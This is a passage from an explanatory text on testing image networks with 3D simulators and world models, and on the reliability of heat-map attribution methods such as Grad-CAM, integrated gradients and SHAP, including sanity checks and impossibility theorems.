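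### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Strike (with) a Pose* to test whether image networks recognise familiar objects from unusual angles. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, which were 20 vehicles and 10 street-related items such as a traffic light. Inception-v3, a network that chooses among 1,000 categories, correctly labelled 83% of the renders from ordinary viewpoints, compared with 77% of real photographs. It therefore had no general difficulty with rendered pictures.

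The researchers then gave each object random rotations and positions against a plain background, so the network couldn't use the surroundings as a clue. For the median object, the network was right only 3.09% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But the random poses included upside-down vehicles and objects so far away that they filled little of the picture. The 3% therefore reflects the full range of views the simulator could draw, many of which a car's camera would very rarely capture.

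Their next experiment is more informative about individual mistakes. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed each pose's numbers one at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives the median results.

| What changed | Share of changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Position, left or right | 42% | 2 pixels |
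| Position, up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% change in apparent size |
| Turn to the left or right | 69% | 10.3° |
| Tip forwards or backwards | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll to one side | 81% | 9.2° |

An 8-degree rotation, which is hard for a person to notice, was enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The last column shows the smallest harmful change in a typical case, so it does not mean that every 8-degree rotation causes an error.

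Alcorn and colleagues also reported that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of a sample of the images that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. This is weak evidence that the networks share mistakes, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of these objects. The result for YOLOv3, a network that locates objects in a picture, is more informative. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, compared with 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently labelled correctly, so these two networks do seem to have trouble with the same poses.

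Training AlexNet on unusual poses of the 30 objects cut its error rate on those objects to 6.7%. On seven objects it had not seen in training, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what those particular 3D models look like from odd angles, and much less about rotation in general. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) explains why adding more data is difficult. Photographing enough objects in unusual poses would be impractical, and rendering them would require a very large collection of high-quality 3D models, which did not exist at the time.

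Newer networks do better, but orientation still causes errors. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested five image networks on 51 objects. Four recognised every upright object and the fifth missed one, but people with unlimited viewing time clearly beat all five on unusual poses. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that more recent image networks also become less accurate as the viewpoint becomes more extreme, some much more than others. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 models that take both pictures and text averaged 87.8% accuracy at detecting whether an object had rotated (guessing would score about 50% if the answers were balanced), but they could not reliably estimate how far.

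### Backgrounds, textures and a cup of coffee

A simulator can control other factors besides pose. With 3DB, the user chooses the objects and surroundings, lists the factors to vary, picks a search method, loads a network and reads the results on a dashboard. Leclerc and colleagues used it to examine ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50 and correctly labels 69.8% of ImageNet's test photographs.

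Researchers placed a coffee mug in 408 different surroundings. The network did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst against indoor and city scenes. If it relied on familiar settings, it should have done best indoors, where mugs usually are. Backgrounds with more edges produced more errors, which suggests that clutter was a bigger problem for the network than an unlikely location.

Another experiment covered objects in the skin of a zebra, a crocodile or one of five other animals. The new textures reduced accuracy by 90–95% on pictures that the network had previously labelled correctly. The wrong answers usually matched the texture better than the object's shape.

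Varying two factors together can expose mistakes that varying either one alone would not. The network usually recognised an orange enlarged to twice its normal size, but failed to recognise it in one brightly lit mountain scene. A user who varied only the size or only the background could easily have missed this.

The mug also shows how a simulator can test a guess about the cause of a mistake. The network did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, and suspected that the network had learned to associate mugs with coffee. They wrote a new control that filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee. The test took one person less than a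 day.

So the liquid influenced the answer, but the network barely recognised the mug to begin with. It labelled the mug correctly in only 13.4% of renders in a simple pose on a white background, compared with 42% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs. A small cue may change a network's answer more easily for an object it recognises this poorly than for one it recognises well.

### Turning failures into a rule

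A list of several thousand failed renders is no easier to think with than a list of weights. Since the simulator recorded the settings behind every picture, a program can search those settings for a short rule that separates the failures from the rest. In this made-up example, the rule is "the network fails when the scene is dark and the camera angle is steep":

| Renders | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
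|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and steeply angled | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All others | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

The rule is right in 90 of the 100 cases where it predicts a failure, and it covers 90 of the 117 failures, or 77%. The network fails on 11.7% of all renders, so it is almost eight times as likely to fail on a render that fits the rule as on an average one.

The share of failures the rule covers depends on how often the simulator drew dark, steeply angled scenes. If only 10 of every 1,000 pictures from a real car were like this, and the failure rates stayed the same, we would expect 9 failures among those 10 and about 30 among the other 990. The network would still fail on 90% of the pictures that fit the rule, but the rule would cover only 23% of all failures.

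The rule also doesn't show that both conditions are necessary. Perhaps the steep angle alone causes the failures, and most of the steep renders happened to be dark. A user can check by re-rendering the 90 failures in bright light with everything else unchanged.

Even a confirmed rule does not identify the cause inside the network. One network's early filters might respond too weakly in the dark. Another's might work well, but a later layer might have learned from photographs in which steeply angled objects were always brightly lit. Both networks could produce the same table. The rule would still help an engineer choose which pictures to use when removing neurons or swapping activations to look for the cause.

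### SEDE: rules for failures in real photographs

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, developed SEDE, a method that produces such rules for real photographs, which come without a list of settings. They tested it on three networks with IEE Sensing, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. Two of the networks classified which of nine directions a person's head was facing, where random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The third marked 27 points on a face, such as the corners of the mouth.

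SEDE first groups the photographs that a network got wrong by their patterns of internal relevance, measured with a heat-map method, on the theory that similar patterns point to a shared cause. For each group, it then runs three searches through the simulator's settings. The first looks for varied renders that the network processes much like the photographs in the group. The second looks for similar renders that make the network fail, and the third looks for near-identical renders that the network gets right. A rule-learning program then compares the failures with the successes. One rule in the paper's worked example predicts an error when the head turns more than 50.34 degrees to the side, where one eye is barely visible.

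The searches are slow because the simulator has to render every candidate. The three searches took an average of 80 hours with the simpler simulator, which took 20 seconds per picture, and 400 hours with the more detailed one, which took 100 seconds.

Fahmy and colleagues obtained rules for 26 of the 31 groups and tested each rule with 500 new renders that fitted it. For 25 of the 26 rules, the network was significantly less accurate on these renders than on random ones. One head-pose network was 87.0% accurate on random renders and between 6.2% and 79.8% accurate on renders that fitted a rule.

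That range is wide, and "significantly less accurate" includes some weak rules. At 79.8%, the network was still right about four times out of five, so anyone who used that rule to predict individual failures would usually be wrong. Across the two head-pose networks, only 6 of the 17 rules described conditions in which the network failed more often than not, so most of the rules are better read as descriptions of riskier conditions.

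Training each network further on renders that fitted its rules raised its accuracy on real photographs, from 80.1% to 86.1% for the face-marking network, and from 51.7% to 56.2% and 51.0% to 69.7% for the two head-pose networks. Training on the same number of random renders made two of the networks worse and raised the third to only 55.6%, so the rules captured something that mattered outside the simulator. The gains are probably overstated, though, because the researchers kept the best of three training attempts by test score, and they appear to have measured the improvement on the same photographs that supplied the failures.

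### When rendered and real pictures disagree

SEDE's rules passed their direct test on renders, but a network's accuracy often differs between renders and photographs. Before the extra training, one head-pose network was right on 87% of renders but only 52% of photographs. The face-marking network was right on 43% of renders and 80% of photographs.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that can arise when a simulation differs from the real world. A simulation that is easier than reality hides failures and so creates false confidence, while one that is harder raises false alarms about failures that never happen on the road.

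One response is to rebuild the simulated scenes with real objects. Leclerc and colleagues made a detailed 3D copy of a studio and chose ten renders of each object, five that the network had labelled correctly and five that it had mislabelled. They then arranged the real objects in the studio to match each render, using a phone app that laid the render over the camera's view. In 85% of cases, the network was either right about both the render and the photograph or wrong about both. Because half of the renders were failures, agreement by chance would have been 50%. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

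This is good evidence that most of the failures were real, but the simulator could still miss many others. Suppose the network fails on 100 of 1,000 renders, and the 85% figure applies equally to the renders it gets right and those it gets wrong. In the real studio, we would expect it to fail on 85 of those 100 scenes and on 135 of the other 900, so more than half of the real failures would be in scenes the network handled correctly in the simulator. The studio was also close to a best case, since few users will have such an accurate copy of the place where they will use their network.

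To check their results, Alcorn and colleagues started with 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and rendered matching scenes. When the photograph showed an unusual view, the network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders. But it mislabels about 97% of random poses, so this result adds little. When the photograph looked ordinary, the network labelled about 45% of the renders correctly, so the simulator failed to reproduce nearly half of those mistakes.

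The problem is harder to study in driving, where each decision changes what the car sees next. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) used a small vehicle and its digital copy to test two driving systems in pure simulation, in two setups that mixed real and virtual parts, and in the real world. Some failures did not carry over from one setup to another. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports the same concern among engineers, who named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to simulate. They also pointed out that a simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing what its cameras recognise.

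A simulator can therefore produce a much more realistic-looking road without becoming any better at predicting when the car will fail to brake. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that only 61 measured more than one kind of result, such as both the match between images and the behaviour of the driving system.

### Factors that nobody thought to vary

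A simulator can only show the effects of features it can change. SEDE found no failing renders for one group of photographs, and Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the people in them were wearing jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. For four other groups, SEDE found no renders that resembled the photographs closely enough. A study that started from renders alone would not have revealed the problem.

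Starting from real failures at least shows where the simulator falls short. If it cannot reproduce a group of failures, that suggests a control is missing. Engineers can then use the photographs to work out which control to add, much as Leclerc and colleagues added one for liquids. This works only for failures that someone has already photographed.

Adding controls also makes the search harder. The simpler of SEDE's simulators has 13 settings. Trying every combination of just ten values per setting would take 10 trillion renders, or about 6 million years at 20 seconds each. Search programs make the task manageable by concentrating on promising regions, so they can miss a rare failure elsewhere even when the simulator can render it.

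### Rebuilding scenes from real drives

Driving researchers have recently tried to narrow the gap by building scenes from recordings. One popular technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in 3D space and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded video. The software can then show the scene from new camera positions.

*Real2Sim* (2026) applies this to recordings published by the robotaxi operator Waymo and models moving objects separately from the background. A user could therefore remove one parked car from a real street without changing the rest of the scene, and check whether the driving network still slows down. The paper's pictures closely match the original video, but the software had used those same frames to build the scene. The pictures don't show how realistic the street looks after such an edit, when the software has to fill in areas the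 camera never saw.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) offers a more direct test of whether appearance matters. It compares a real drive on a public road with two simulated versions, one rendered by the driving simulator CARLA and the other using Gaussian splatting for the camera images. If the driving system behaves normally only in the version with realistic images, CARLA's appearance probably caused the difference. The engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* consider Gaussian splatting promising but say it still handles materials, reflections and objects that change shape poorly.

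Conventional simulators remain useful where control matters more than realism. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each altered route in the CARLA simulator with an ordinary version that has the same location and traffic, so a difference in driving suggests that the alteration caused it. The paper does not claim that its results carry over directly to real roads.

### Asking a learned world model "what if?"

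A learned world model instead generates the scene with a neural network trained on large amounts of video. Waymo (2026) describes one that users can control through the car's actions, the layout of the scene or written instructions. Its examples include encounters with an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the company uses the model to explore situations that its cars have never encountered. This partly solves the problem of missing factors, because users can request an elephant without first building a control for it, but they still have to think of which situations to test.

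However, a world model may change more than the user asked for. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, give the example of a recorded drive in which a red car comes out of a side street. When a user asks what the camera would have seen if the driver had accelerated, the model leaves out the red car, which would still have appeared.

The usual way of asking the question explains the omission. Let H be the video up to the moment when the driver's action changes, F the rest of the recording, a the new action and Y the resulting video. The user wants the first of these probabilities, but the model normally supplies the second:

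- p(Y under action a | H, F)
- p(Y | H, a)

The second leaves out F, the only part of the recording that shows the red car. If a car comes out of the side street in one of every ten drives that begin this way, a perfectly trained model should include it in only a tenth of its videos, even though it appeared in this recording. An engineer who compared the recording with the generated video might think the acceleration caused an effect that came from the missing car.

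Zhang and colleagues measured the problem in CARLA, where they could replay the same events with a different action. Two world models failed to match the replays. The results improved substantially when the researchers copied what the original camera had seen into the new viewpoint and had the model fill in only the rest. Their test covers only the first second or so after the action changes, before other drivers have had much time to react.

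*BranchDrive* (2026) offers a similar check. It provides sets of alternative futures that a conventional simulator generated from the same starting point. Researchers can compare a world model's predictions with these futures without treating another model's generated video as the truth.

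## Do heat maps show what a decision depended on?

Heat maps sometimes show what a decision depended on, and a few have exposed classifiers that relied on printed marks instead of the subject of the picture. But some heat maps barely change when researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers, and even the better methods often misjudge which parts of a picture mattered most. A heat map, unlike a scene simulator, has to explain one answer to one picture, and methods vary in how they define a part's contribution to that answer.

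### Gradients, relevance and baselines

The simplest heat map is a gradient map. Training uses gradients to adjust weights, but here the weights stay fixed. For each pixel xᵢ, the software computes how fast the score S for a chosen category would change if that pixel changed slightly:

- gradient map: ∂S/∂xᵢ

In the small network from the first section, inputs of 2 and 3 gave h1 = 0, h2 = 4 and an output of 8. Only h2 is active, so for nearby inputs the output is 2 × (−first input + 2 × second input). The gradient is therefore −2 for the first input and 4 for the second.

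A gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, which may be very different from what that input contributed to the output. Suppose a network outputs min(1, x) and x is 3. Changing x slightly has no effect, so the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation.

One partial remedy is to multiply each gradient by its input. In the small network this gives 2 × −2 = −4 and 3 × 4 = 12, which add up to the output of 8.

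Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the neurons that produced it, one layer at a time. If aᵢ is a neuron's activation and wᵢⱼ its weight into neuron j of the next layer, its relevance is:

- Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ the sum of all such products feeding neuron j) × Rⱼ

In the small network, h2 produced the whole output, so it receives all 8 units of relevance. Its activation of 4 is the sum of −2 from the first input and 6 from the second, so the first input gets −2/4 × 8 = −4 and the second gets 6/4 × 8 = 12. These results match the previous method's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this among the known equivalences for ReLU networks without biases. Other versions of the rule treat positive and negative contributions differently and can give different results.

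Integrated gradients deals with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline b, such as a black picture, that stands for the absence of information. The software moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

- IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

For min(1, x) at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 after that. The average gradient is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 = 1, so x gets credit for the whole output.

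The contributions that integrated gradients assigns depend heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the small network's inputs get −4 and 12. With a baseline of (2, 1), the first input gets 0, because its value matches the baseline, and the second gets 5, the difference between the network's output of 8 and the baseline's output of 3. In a photograph, a black baseline gives every black pixel a contribution of zero, even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour.

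### Grad-CAM on two small feature maps

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer instead of on pixels. It first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient of the category's score across that map, then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values:

- wₖ = the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions
- heat map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Suppose the layer has two 2 × 2 feature maps with weights of 0.5 and −1.

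| Position | Map A | Map B | 0.5·A − 1·B | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The software then stretches the result over the photograph, where the top left quarter lights up and the rest stays dark. The final ReLU has removed the evidence against the category. If the network's score is the sum of the fourth column, it is 2 − 2 = 0, and removing whatever is at the bottom right would raise it to 2, but the heat map gives a user no reason to look there.

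Stretching also limits the detail. Many networks reduce a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels to feature maps of 7 × 7, so each cell of the heat map covers 1,024 pixels.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs. The software adds the inputs to a baseline one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and there are d inputs in all, then input i receives:

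- φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The small network's two inputs can be added in only two orders. From a baseline of (0, 0), adding the first input raises the output from 0 to 6, and adding the second then raises it to 8. In the other order, adding the second input raises the output from 0 to 12, and adding the first then lowers it to 8. Averaged over the two orders, the first input's effect is (6 − 4) ÷ 2 = 1, and the second's is (2 + 12) ÷ 2 = 7.

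| Method | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −4 | 12 | 8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −4 | 12 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −4 | 12 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the first input's effect on the output opposite signs, even though both use the same baseline and are calculated correctly. The first input lowers the output when the second is present and raises it when the second is absent. Shapley values average these two cases, while the straight path of integrated gradients only passes through points where both inputs are present.

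Averaging over orders helps with redundancy. In the earlier example of a network that outputs min(1, h1 + h2), removing either neuron alone had no effect, but Shapley values give each neuron half the credit. They split the credit the same way when the output is ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), where both neurons are necessary, so a user cannot tell from the values whether one neuron would have been enough.

Exact Shapley values are rarely practical to compute for pictures, because even a 7 × 7 grid of squares has about 563 trillion possible subsets. Programs such as SHAP estimate the values instead. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes one such method, GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at randomly disturbed points between a baseline and the input. The method assumes that the network behaves almost linearly between the baseline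 and the input, and that the input features are independent of one another, which neighbouring pixels seldom are.

### A copyright mark and a letter "R"

The best argument for heat maps is that they have exposed faults nobody was looking for. In 2017 Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, described a comparison of two publicly available programs that recognised horses in photographs. A method that traced each answer backwards showed that one program responded to the horses' bodies, while the other focused on copyright marks from riding associations and forums for horse lovers. The second program had a high success rate without having learned what a horse looks like.

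A team at Oregon State University found a similar fault in a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Its heat-map method, presented in *iGOS++* (2020), searches for a small region that lowers the network's confidence when blurred and preserves its answer when everything else is blurred. On some X-rays, this region was a printed character in the corner. One such character was a large "R" that marked the right side of the image (Frandzel, *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, 2022).

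In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the team describes how it followed this up. When they blurred the chest and left only the character sharp, the network still diagnosed COVID-19. Removing the characters from the data then made classifiers significantly better at handling new X-rays. The heat map had suggested that the diagnosis depended on the character, and these two interventions provided much stronger evidence that it did.

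The choice of method also mattered. Grad-CAM's coarse heat map for the same network highlighted only the general area of the chest, which would have reassured a doctor. Researchers can't tell from cases like these how many faults heat maps miss. To count them, they have to plant the faults themselves.

### Heat maps of a network with random weights

A heat map that explains a trained network should change if the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output and working back to the first layer, and after each step they compared the new heat map with the original.

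Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to these two methods' crisp outlines of a bird, even though the outlines looked like an explanation of why the network had recognised the bird.

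For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the correlation between the pixel rankings in the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored whether each pixel's contribution was positive or negative, much of the similarity remained, and people could still make out the bird. Multiplying by the input preserves the shape. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, for example, every background pixel is 0, so its contribution is 0 whatever the gradient is.

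In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new pictures, because they had learned no general link between pictures and labels. Their integrated-gradients maps still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted them as explanations.

Later work qualifies the verdict on Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that the test result depends on the pictures. In an ordinary photograph, the main object usually has the strongest edges and also determines the label, so a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and, like plain gradients, passed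 the modified test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result also depends on how researchers randomise the weights.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of image network, and the heat maps changed considerably when the weights did. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that the original maps were right, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass.

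### Birds with removable parts

To check whether a heat map is right, researchers need to know what mattered to the network. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured this using a simulator that draws 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They trained networks to tell the species apart. They could then re-render any test picture without the bird's beak, for example, and measure how far the network's score fell. The training pictures included birds with missing parts, which avoids the problem with black rectangles described earlier.

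The researchers tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method on 500 pictures. One test compared a heat map's ranking of the five parts with their ranking by the actual fall in score. The paper rescales the correlation between the two rankings so that 0.5 means no relation. The table uses the original scale, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
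|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

RISE covers random parts of the picture many times and records how the score changes. It achieved the best result of all 24 combinations, 0.58, on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides a picture into patches and uses attention to combine them. Gradient × input did worst, ranking the parts barely better than chance. No method was reliable across all three networks, so a good result on one network is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

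The heat maps scored higher on an easier test. Hesse and colleagues chose two other species, each of which shared two different parts with the bird in the picture, and asked for a heat map for each species. A good map should highlight the parts the bird shares with that species. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Integrated gradients was right in 92%, 98% and 91% of comparisons on the three networks. Grad-CAM was right in 93% and 78% on the first two, but 48% on the vision transformer.

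Hesse and colleagues concluded that existing methods tend to find the important areas but cannot reliably show which of them matters more. The test itself may have caused some of the low correlations. Removing one part at a time understates the importance of parts that can substitute for each other, as it did with redundant neurons, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified network that handles each part separately. The networks also worked on cartoons, and they recommend using natural photographs as well.

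*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed SHAP scores for sparse autoencoder features in a language model, then removed features to see how the output changed. On 100 sentences, scores computed for each sentence identified important features better than scores averaged over many sentences. This advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence. The sentence-level scores had mainly picked up which features were active, which can be read directly from the activations without SHAP. They were still better at predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output.

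### Comparing heat maps with doctors' outlines

Medical researchers often judge a heat map by whether it covers the diseased area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with a benchmark that human experts set. Grad-CAM generally located disease best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the experts. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the experts on small areas and complicated shapes, as expected from its coarse grid. It did better when the network was more confident.

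Grad-CAM did well in the study *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. On 912 scans, the area shared by its heat maps and radiologists' outlines was on average 0.72 of the total area the two covered. For two shapes of equal size, that means about 84% of each lies inside the other. The hottest point was on the lesion in 91% of cases. A random point would rarely land on a lesion, since lesions usually occupy a small part of a scan.

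Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or thorax. This is less impressive than it looks, because the thorax fills most of a chest X-ray and a map placed at random would often do the same. The review also included only X-rays that the network had classified correctly, and 9% of the maps still highlighted irrelevant artefacts.

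None of these studies directly measures whether the heat map is faithful. As with the skin-lesion network in the first section, a faithful map of the Oregon State COVID network would have looked wrong, because it would have highlighted the letter in the corner. Saporta and colleagues note that a poorly placed map may be the fault of the network or of the method. Good overlap can also mislead. The Oregon State team used a method that scored well at locating objects, but later learned that such maps tend to follow strong edges whether or not the network's answer depends on them.

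Better networks may not make heat maps more reliable. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* found that larger image networks did not consistently produce better explanations, as measured by localisation.

### Several heat maps for one answer

Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work.

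Some heat maps disagree because their definitions differ, as the small network showed. Others may disagree because several parts of a picture are each enough for the network to reach the same answer. The Oregon State team divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7 × 7 grids and searched for the smallest sets of squares that preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence. In about 80% of photographs, a fifth of the picture or less was enough. About 30% had more than one such set, even though the sets could share at most one square. If a network can recognise a school bus from either its front or its wheels, one heat map may show the front and another the wheels. Both can be right, but either would mislead a user who took it for the whole explanation.

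*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree on them. This could make networks easier to explain, but agreement alone is weak evidence that a heat map shows what a decision depended on. On some networks, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation always agree because they are the same calculation.

### The impossibility theorem

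Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some of the failures have a mathematical cause. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Complete: the contributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline.
- Linear: if one network's output is the sum of two others', its contributions are the sums of theirs.

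SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the possible networks are varied enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther away, which is easily true of neural networks. It also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. For example, a black picture lies outside it when the user asks about small changes to a photograph.

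An example with one input shows why this causes trouble. The input is 5, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether increasing the input slightly would raise the output. Consider two networks:

- P = ReLU(x − 3)
- Q = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 3.5)

Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so any complete method must give the input a contribution of 2 in both. Yet increasing the input raises P's output and lowers Q's, because Q's output rises to 3.5 and then falls. A user who sees only the 2 must give the same answer for both networks when asked whether increasing the input raises the output, and will be wrong about one of them, which is no better on average than guessing at random.

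With many inputs, completeness fixes only the total of the contributions. Because SHAP and integrated gradients are also linear, their individual contributions don't reliably show how a network behaves near the photograph. Suppose we add to a network a function of one input that is zero everywhere near the photograph but not at the baseline. The network behaves as before on the photograph and all similar ones, but that input's contribution changes by whatever amount we choose. Two networks with opposite behaviour near the photograph can therefore give the same input the same contribution.

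The theorem applies to practical questions, such as whether a network relies on an irrelevant feature, or what a rejected loan applicant could change to be approved. It is a worst-case result, proving that no rule for reading these contributions can be guaranteed to beat guessing on such questions. Some SHAP charts may still be useful.

The theorem also leaves users several options. A plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and in the example it gives the right answers of +1 for P and −1 for Q. Complete methods still correctly divide the output's difference from the baseline among the inputs, if that is what the user wants to know. A user with a specific question can investigate it by running the network repeatedly on changed inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues found can outperform more complicated methods.

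### Narrower claims and extra information

Some researchers have responded by changing the methods. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a more local version of SHAP, because distant behaviour can distort the original. This version gives up completeness with respect to a distant baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that no strictly local method can have this property. For example, the input to the network min(1, x) has no effect near x = 3, so a strictly local method must give it 0 there, while a complete method with a baseline of 0 must give it 1.

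*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that contributions assigned to single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated. It proposes assigning contributions to groups of inputs instead. A group could show that h1 and h2 matter only together, which their separate Shapley values of one half each could not.

Other researchers combine the explanation with information about the network. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation rules out any behaviour that the prediction had not already ruled out. If the network could be any smooth function, its gradient at one input rules out nothing about its answers to other inputs, because the gradient could change immediately. The gradient becomes useful if the user also knows a limit on how fast it can change. For example, if the gradient is 1 and can change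 by at most 0.5 for each unit of input, increasing the input by one unit must raise the output by at least 0.75. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP on decision trees, where the scores become informative if the trees are shallow. Their proofs concern tabular data, and they leave images to future work.

Retraining a network can also change which inputs it relies on most. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs carry overlapping information. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not the sum of the inputs' contributions. If income and house price predict a loan default equally well, one trained network may rely mainly on income and another, equally accurate, on house price. A faithful ranking has to change with the network, so a bank could report a different main reason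 after routine retraining, and both reports could be true.

Defenders of these methods think critics often ask too much. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as a modelling choice that researchers should report with the heat map, because "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) argues that SHAP's known shortcomings come from how it defines the value of a set of inputs, and that corrected scores are safe to use. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many of the criticisms as guidance for research but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have settled exactly what it measures.

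The X-ray case supports a modest version of this defence. Running the network on changed inputs is a better test than a heat map of whether a printed letter matters, but someone first has to think of testing the letter. That idea came from the heat map, which would have been useful even if several other maps had produced no useful ideas, because blurring the chest in an X-ray and running the network again takes very little effort.

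## Can pictures or descriptions say what a single neuron does?

A picture or short description can often show what makes a neuron respond most strongly. Both are less reliable for its weaker responses, and neither shows by itself how the neuron affects the network's answer. These tools are meant to describe how one neuron behaves on every input, whereas a heat map explains the network's answer to a single input.

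A full account of a neuron has to cover both what activates it and how its activation affects later layers. In the small network from the first section, h1 is active when the first input exceeds the second, and each unit of its activation adds 3 to the output. Most of the tools describe only what activates a neuron.

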